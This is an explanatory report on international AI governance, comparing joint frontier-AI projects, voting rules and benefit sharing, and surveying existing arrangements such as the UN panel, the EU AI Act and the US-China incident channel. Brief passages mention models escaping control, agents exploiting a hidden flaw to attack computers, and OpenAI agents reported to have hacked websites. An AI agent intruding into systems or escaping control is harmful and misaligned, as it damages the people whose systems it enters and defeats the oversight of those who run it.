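A treaty that halts large training runs tries to prevent anyone from having a dangerous capability, such as a model that could help a small team design a new virus. A joint project would build that model but put it under the control of, say, ten governments instead of one company or country. The model could still leak or escape control, so joint projects address the fear of another state's dominance more directly than the fear of an accident. They could also make accidents less likely if their members stopped racing one another, and some designs would ban frontier training outside the project.

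People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva where European states share particle accelerators that few could afford alone, but they use the name for different kinds of projects. According to the LessWrong essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. Some would test companies' models, while others would build competing ones. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses the term for a single civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies.

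| Design | Members | Votes | Money | Hardware | Custody of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European research centre | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | National representatives decide strategy | €30–35 billion over three years | Hubs in member countries | Public, licensed or kept inside, depending on the danger |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Nine founders, and others that buy in | In proportion to investment, 52% for the US | Members and companies buy shares | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | Founders each hold a part |
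| Allied partnership | US, allies and companies | None, the US decides | Governments and companies | US | The project, and perhaps licensed bodies in allied countries |
| European Future AI Initiative | Seven EU countries so far | Not announced | Over €1 billion in money and services, mostly private | Public computers, at sites not yet named | Not settled |

### A research centre

Cairne, a European network of AI researchers, has listed what made the original CERN work. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, the list includes a founding treaty, a governing body to which each country sends both a scientist and a political delegate, and stable funding from public money alone, which keeps companies from steering the research.

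*Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a centre that differs from that model in two ways. It would accept company money, and it would use an existing EU legal form, the joint undertaking, because a new treaty could take years. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, is a joint undertaking and started work ten months after it was proposed. About €25 billion of the proposed centre's budget would go to data centres. Full members would have votes and access to sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and see only less sensitive work.

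The centre would at first publish its models for anyone to use. If a model were too dangerous to publish, the centre would license the parameters to trusted firms. It would run the most dangerous models itself and sell access to them. A published model gives a country independence because nobody can take it back. But countries would get less independence as the models became more powerful, which is when they would want it most.

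A centre that only studied safety would cost less. But Chatham House, the British think tank, points out that such a centre would need privileged access to companies' best models. Unless a law required that access, the companies could set the terms, as Anthropic did with METR.

### The satellite model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, uses Intelsat as proof that states can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested in the system and paid to use it, and in return received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information.

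Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at first and never less than 50.5 per cent under the first agreement. It could block any decision, but needed another 12.5 per cent from other members to pass important ones. For budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so with their support the United States could pass such a decision after the delay even if the Europeans opposed it.

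Negotiations took only two years, partly because the United States kept them small and left the hardest questions to a later agreement. That agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent. The United States had accepted less influence later in return for control over the early choices. MacAskill and Hadshar note that it may refuse such a trade over AI if it expects its lead to grow.

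Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, although it makes most of the leading AI chips, so that China could join more easily later. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because he wants the project to be far enough ahead that it can slow down at the most dangerous stage.

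The other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent of the shares. Countries outside the project that behaved well would get 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale, including to companies, which would receive profits but no votes. The United States could settle most questions alone, but deploying a model or publishing its parameters would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

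The requirement for the founders' agreement is essential. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, enough to pass a two-thirds vote by itself. MacAskill's summary includes the requirement, but the voting clause in his draft treaty omits it.

He also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the data centres once it has AGI. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's parameters and give each founder a part, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. But the chips need usable parameters while a model is running, so guards at an American data centre might be able to copy them then. The guards might also disconnect the kill switch before the leaders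 of Canada or Japan could use it.

### A veto with less than half the votes

A member can block a decision alone if the others together have too few votes to pass it. Suppose Arvia and Belmar set up a project with two more invented countries. Arvia has 40 per cent of the votes, Belmar 30, Corland 20 and Dunmere 10.

| Votes needed to pass a decision | Members that can block it alone |
|---|---|
| More than half | None |
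| Two thirds | Arvia |
| Three quarters | Arvia and Belmar |

Under a two-thirds rule, the other three members have only 60 per cent of the votes between them, so they cannot pass anything without Arvia. Arvia needs the support of either Belmar or both Corland and Dunmere. Corland has twice as many votes as Dunmere but no more influence, because each one's vote changes the result only when Arvia has the other's support but not Belmar's.

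The effect of a veto also depends on what happens if no decision passes. If every training run needs approval, Arvia can block any run. If training continues until two thirds vote to stop it, Arvia can keep a run going even if everyone else wants it to end.

### The American partnership and the entente

Belfield thinks Washington would be unlikely to give its allies formal votes. In the allied partnership he proposes, the US government would make the decisions after consulting allies and companies, which could leave if they disliked the results. The closest precedent he cites is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get different levels of access. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. Allies could use the finished model over the internet, or licensed organisations in their countries could hold copies and adapt them.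 Inspectors would monitor those organisations, much as they monitor nuclear power stations that receive enriched uranium.

Allies would have the most influence before they joined, because if they left later they could not take the cluster they had paid for on American soil. MacAskill therefore wants them to form a coalition first and bargain together. Belfield suggests that they could threaten to build AI without the United States, using Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He admits that the threat is weak because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection. European governments considered a similar threat before joining Intelsat, then realised they lacked the technology to carry it out.

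In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposes an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, deny its adversaries chips, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off accepting than competing. This is a bargaining strategy, with no voting shares or common laboratory. His 2026 plan for a slower pace puts more weight on verified agreements with authoritarian governments, but still calls for democracies to stay ahead and for chip controls.

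A larger lead for the coalition gives other countries more reason to accept its offer, but also gives the coalition less reason to keep its promises once they have accepted. Amodei's strategy would be more convincing to a country outside the coalition if the country received something the coalition could not take back, such as chips located in that country.

### What governments have backed

The government-backed plans in late 2026 are mostly European and much smaller. On 2 December, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* explains that a consortium of states will be a shareholder in a non-profit laboratory, which will hire the researchers and choose the projects. Private partners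 have promised €800 million in money, computing time and engineering help over five years. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

EFAI differs from both CERN and CFG's blueprint. Its promised resources are mostly private, and their total value is about a thirtieth of what CFG thought necessary. The governments are also considering whether to provide 100 million hours of GPU time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip ran at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a year's supply would cover one training run of 10^26 operations and leave less than a third for everything else.

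With so little computing power, EFAI could hardly compete with the largest companies by training bigger versions of the same models. It plans to study other methods, such as models that predict how a physical scene will change after an action. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) calls this "sovereign AI research", but one of its founding partners is the American chipmaker AMD. EFAI could give Europe its own researchers and models while leaving it dependent on foreign chips.

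Eighteen of the EU's 27 governments have promised a total of about €3 billion towards seven large AI data centres, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investiască miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. Public money will cover at most 35 per cent of the cost. These "gigafactories" would give European developers more compute, but they are not a joint effort to build one model.

AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* describes a looser plan, reaching beyond Europe, to test whether many institutions can develop a frontier model together. Organisations from Switzerland, India, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore are taking part, but the AI Alliance, an industry-founded non-profit, runs the project.

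No government appears to have adopted MacAskill's or Belfield's design. The San Francisco Declaration has some of the same members, but it covers supply chains and protecting technology, not a shared model. US policy partly matches Amodei's entente, since Washington already restricts China's access to chips, but in June it also cut off its own allies from Fable 5.

### Sharing the benefits

A country can share in the benefits of AI without helping to build it. The form of the help it receives determines how much it would keep if the provider stopped helping.

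| Form of sharing | Example | What remains after the giver withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Cheap use of a frontier model over the internet | Only the work already done with it |
| Compute | Hours in a foreign data centre | Nothing further |
| Compute | Chips in the recipient's own data centre | The chips, until they wear out or become obsolete |
| Income | A share of the project's profits | Money already paid |
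| Help with adoption | Training for nurses, or data in a local language | The skills and data |

Most offers of access to advanced AI can be withdrawn. Under a European Commission scheme, companies including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind have pledged resources to researchers, such as models, computing time or training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that the Commission will review the pledges every year. Such access may be enough for a scientist with a two-year project, but a tax office needs to know that its model will still work in ten years. A written guarantee helps if the provider would lose something by breaking it. A copy of the model's parameters is safer, provided the recipient has enough chips to run the model.

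MacAskill's plan combines several of these forms. Countries that do not train their own frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access, permission to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10 per cent of the equity, half divided equally among countries and half according to population.

Suppose the project earns $600 billion in a year and 150 countries with 5 billion people qualify. Their share is $60 billion, half divided equally among countries and half by population, so each country gets $200 million plus $6 per inhabitant. A country of 50 million receives $500 million, or $10 a person. An island state of 100,000 receives about $2,000 a person. For most people in the world, cheap and reliable access to a good AI doctor might be worth more than the money.

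Belfield adds that rich countries share more when they need something in return. For example, an international agreement on genetic resources provides for benefits to the countries that supply them. Poor countries might similarly bargain by offering data or help in preventing AI misuse, since an attack launched from their territory could harm people anywhere. He leaves open how much bargaining power this would give them.

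### The states left out

A joint project can end the race among its members and make the race with everyone else more dangerous. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues helps to show when this would happen. Suppose no team knows any team's capability and µ, the importance of skill, is 1. Each team's safety level is then 1 / (enmity × number of teams):

| Before the merger | Safety level | After the merger | Safety level |
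|---|---|---|---|
| 3 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0.5 |

A merger makes the race safer only if it reduces the number of teams by a larger factor than it increases enmity. If enmity doubles, going from five teams to two makes the race safer, because the number of teams falls by a factor of 2.5, but going from three to two does not, because the number falls by a factor of only 1.5. A project that united nearly all developers could therefore make the race safer even if it angered the last one, while a project that united two out of three might do more harm than good. The formula does not account for the merged team's probable lead, which could let it take more care, or for the chance that its rival would respond with theft or sabotage.

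Intelsat did not provoke a dangerous contest. The Soviet Union launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it stayed small. But the Soviet Union had little need for an international satellite network, since most of its long-distance calls were domestic, and Intelsat did not threaten its survival. An American-led monopoly on AGI might threaten the survival of rival states, especially if the bloc that held it could outgrow the rest of the world.

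MacAskill would let China join as a non-founding member or share the benefits from outside. Either way, China could not train its own frontier model without the project's permission. China would probably not accept restricted access to an American-led model in place of its own, since it has limited even its imports of American chips. Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of spying. He argues that China would still have less to fear from the partnership than from a purely American project, because the United States could not easily persuade several allies to join a surprise attack in secret. The partnership could also tell China when a training run would start and share edited test results.

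A project led by the United Nations could include everyone from the start. MacAskill considers it more legitimate but less feasible, since it would need larger concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council. European projects are no less competitive in tone. At EFAI's launch meeting, President Macron said "we want to win this race", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Because EFAI's members have not promised to stop developing AI elsewhere, the initiative adds a competitor without removing any.

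### Leaks, delays and a single point of failure

Every additional member of a joint project gives spies another way in. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging Soviet spies in the American atomic bomb project, was a British citizen. Belfield replies that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with its closest allies and that governments can protect a model better than companies can. That protection would require intrusive background checks and windowless rooms without personal phones, which could drive away the researchers the project needs.

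Joint projects can also be slow. The F-35 is notorious for delays and rising costs. EuroHPC started quickly but hired slowly, and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. Intelsat is the best counterexample, since it covered every inhabited continent five years after its founding. One member dominated it and a private company managed the work, so its speed came partly from giving the other members less control.

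If everyone uses one model, one hidden flaw can affect them all. Suppose any developer has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one misses such a flaw is about 41 per cent. Five developers are still safer if the flaw makes a model give bad medical advice, because only the users of the faulty models suffer, but one developer is safer if the flaw lets AI agents escape and attack computers everywhere, because a single escape harms everyone. A joint project might also reduce the 10 per cent chance by testing for longer.

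Belfield accepts that his partnership would concentrate power, perhaps reducing four leading projects to one, but argues that the cost of frontier AI is already limiting it to very few developers, and that allies, Congress and the courts could check the project. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than one country acting alone, because each member would demand protection from the others. But a monopoly also removes the protection customers get from competition. When Washington cut off access to Fable 5, users could turn to another company's model. If the only frontier developer cut them off, they would have to use an older or weaker model.

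## International arrangements in force and what they require

States have implemented very few of the proposals for limiting or sharing advanced AI. No international agreement caps the size of a training run, and only the European Union gives officials from outside a developer's country a legal right to examine the developer's models. The other arrangements are for assessing evidence, exchanging information or setting norms, and most require little of states that they would not do anyway.

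### Assessing the evidence

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They write a yearly summary of the evidence, which must be useful to policymakers without recommending policies. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

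The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments. The UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session in summer 2026, and the panel's first report informed the discussion, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Under the founding resolution, the two co-chairs write a summary of the session. Neither the summary nor the panel's report obliges a state to change its laws or restrain a company.

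The panel is most useful to countries without a frontier developer. If their officials have to judge a proposed safety standard, they can use an assessment that no AI company or rival government wrote. But the panel cannot make a company hand over data, and its experts start with much less access than METR had at Anthropic.

### Summits, institutes and China's proposed organisation

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At the Seoul summit the next year, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. These promises are voluntary, and no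 government can enforce them through the summits.

Later summits gave safety less attention. About 60 countries signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and focused more on development and access. Each host chooses the theme and pays for the meeting, and there is no permanent staff to check whether anyone kept the promises made at the previous summit.

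National AI safety institutes do more technical work. Britain gave the team that became its institute an initial £100 million, while the American institute started with about $10 million. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union, but not China, formed a network of such bodies. In the network's first joint exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's open-weight models and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two governments could therefore test the same model and honestly disagree about whether it is dangerous, which is a good reason to agree on methods before negotiating limits. Members decide for themselves which models to test and what to do about a bad result.

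China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 as a body for sharing technology, helping developing countries and bringing national rules closer together. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A partnership does not by itself give a country membership of a new organisation or a vote on its budget and rules. If the organisation offers its members chips or training, it could help them more than the UN's meetings do. Common rules would restrain China only if the other members could adopt them against its wishes.

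### Two sets of legal duties

The Council of Europe opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Signatories include the United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Japan. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. In its first year it gained more than a dozen signatures but no ratifications.

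A state that ratifies the convention must ensure that its public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must assess the risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. For private companies, it can either apply the convention's rules directly or take other suitable measures. Every party reports to a conference of the parties, and those outside the Council of Europe help pay for the conference's work.

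The convention's exemptions cover most of what makes AI a source of international power. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all, and it covers research on systems not yet available for use only if testing them could interfere with people's rights. A government could therefore ratify the convention and still build a secret model for cyberattacks. The convention would be more useful for protecting individuals, such as someone wrongly refused benefits by a welfare office's software.

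The European Union's AI Act requires developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, to assess serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, examine a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its leverage comes from access to the European market, so the Commission has little power over a model that a company or government keeps for its own use.

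### How Washington and Beijing came to talk

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations: the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two governments then had no official AI dialogue for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed to start one in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, calls the gap remarkable given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents.

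Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations and met Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments published separate accounts. The American wording below comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and most of the Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

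| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

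The last Chinese phrase comes from a separate statement reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account that Xi liked the new name. The disagreement is harmless as long as both governments use the two terms for the same technology. But a treaty duty to report "super intelligence" incidents might not cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a bank.

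In both accounts, the two countries commit to talk but not to limit anything. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Sharing test methods would help each government better understand the other's claims about safety, but a government can explain how it tests whether models can help with biological weapons without revealing how its own models scored.

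In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump agreed to the US-China talks partly because Trump is confident of the American lead. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times instead believe Washington wanted talks because it feared losing that lead. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, says Chinese officials also worry that the United States does not regulate its most advanced models enough.

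### What an incident channel has to do

The channel's main purpose is to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

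For the channel to help, the company has to notice what its agents have done and tell its own government. Officials then have to decide that the event counts as an incident and get a message in time to someone in Beijing who has the authority to hold back a response. When the agreement came out, nobody outside the two governments knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking what would count as an incident and who would staff each end of the channel.

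A message also has to be believable, because a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident too. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington ordered a break-in. If a guilty government would send the same denial as an innocent one, the chance stays at 20 per cent after a denial. If Washington also hands over the agents' records, which a guilty government could fake convincingly only one time in ten, the chance falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4 per cent. But the records might reveal how an American company builds its agents, so the channel can create the same conflict between openness and security as inspections do.

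Some people compare the US-China channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963. The hotline gave leaders a way to talk but came with no rules on when they had to use it. In 1971, the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The US-China channel has no published equivalent of the 1971 agreement.

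China also stopped using a crisis line when it suspended military contacts in August 2022, in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. China and the United States agreed to restore the contacts in November 2023 but used them little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better crisis communication. This is separate from the AI channel, so if AI agents got into a military network, officials would first have to work out which line to use.

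That record supports the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) for regular talks in quiet times. Officials who already know their counterparts can ask a quick question without making it look like a confrontation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America also sees a channel for sharing observations of incidents as an important starting point, even if the talks achieve little else.

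### A spoken promise about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
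- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These promises differ a great deal. If a general approves an operation in the morning and an AI system then picks 500 targets during the day without asking anyone, the general has kept the third promise but broken the first. Even the first might allow an officer to approve each target after a two-second glance, since that officer was "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

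The written record from Shenzhen does not show which promise the leaders made. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration with four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. The declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said separately that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good. On the same day, he rejected "globalist regulation" of AI at the APEC summit.

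Xi and President Biden had made a clearer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting. The promise covered one decision, so both sides knew roughly what it meant, and officials could later quote it to each other. It was also easy to make, because neither country had an obvious reason to give that decision to a machine.

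The Shenzhen understanding covers far more of what armed forces do, and would demand more of them if they followed the strictest version. But only one side has described this promise in public, so it is easy to deny or reinterpret. Neither promise came with a way to check it. An inspector would have to see how the other side's command software works, which a military would be very reluctant to show a rival.

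### What the arrangements can do

An international system that restrained advanced AI would need to establish shared facts, set limits, check compliance and respond to violations.

| Arrangement | Shared facts | Limits | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | A yearly report | None | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Exchange of views | None | None | None |
| AI summits | International AI Safety Report | Voluntary promises | Companies report on themselves | None |
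| Institute network | Common test methods | None | Some joint tests, no right of access | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | Shared technology and skills | None binding | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention, for states that ratify it | Reports to other parties | Human rights duties with wide exemptions | National oversight | National authorities |
| EU AI Act | Incident reports and technical documents | Duties to reduce risk, no cap on capability | The Commission can examine models | Fines and limits on sale in the EU |
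| US-China dialogue and channel | Alerts and test methods, if both agree | None | None | None |
| 2024 nuclear statement | None | Human control over nuclear use | None | None |
| Shenzhen understanding | None | Human involvement, with unclear scope | None | None |

Most of the arrangements help states share information, which requires them to give up the least. Two cover military decisions, but neither has any verification. Only one has strong verification and enforcement, and it excludes military systems.

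### Stepping stones and substitutes

Supporters of weak arrangements can point to the treaties protecting the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly obliged its members to cooperate on research and exchange information. It set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were damaging the ozone layer, but it gave negotiators a place to meet, a scientific process and a procedure for adding binding rules. Two years later, many of the same governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments banned them almost completely, and every country joined.

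International forest policy is a discouraging comparison. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992 and adopted non-binding principles instead. After years of further meetings, they created the UN Forum on Forests in 2000, which cannot require any country to cut down fewer trees. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argues that states sometimes create such "empty institutions" deliberately. Governments can point to the meetings when voters ask what they are doing, and can resist proposals for a stronger body by saying that an institution already exists.

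A few companies made most CFCs, much as a few companies make the best AI models, but the ozone talks had two advantages that AI talks lack. Chemists developed substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration, whereas nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that offers the same benefits without the dangers. CFCs also gave no country power over another, so a government could give them up without fearing a rival that kept them.

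The two cases suggest two steps that would count as progress. Defining an AI incident and setting a deadline for reporting one would make the US-China channel more like the 1971 nuclear agreement. Putting the Shenzhen understanding in writing and naming the decisions reserved for people would give each side something specific to hold the other to. Another round of talks that achieved neither would be more like the forest negotiations, though it might still help officials get to know each other before a crisis.
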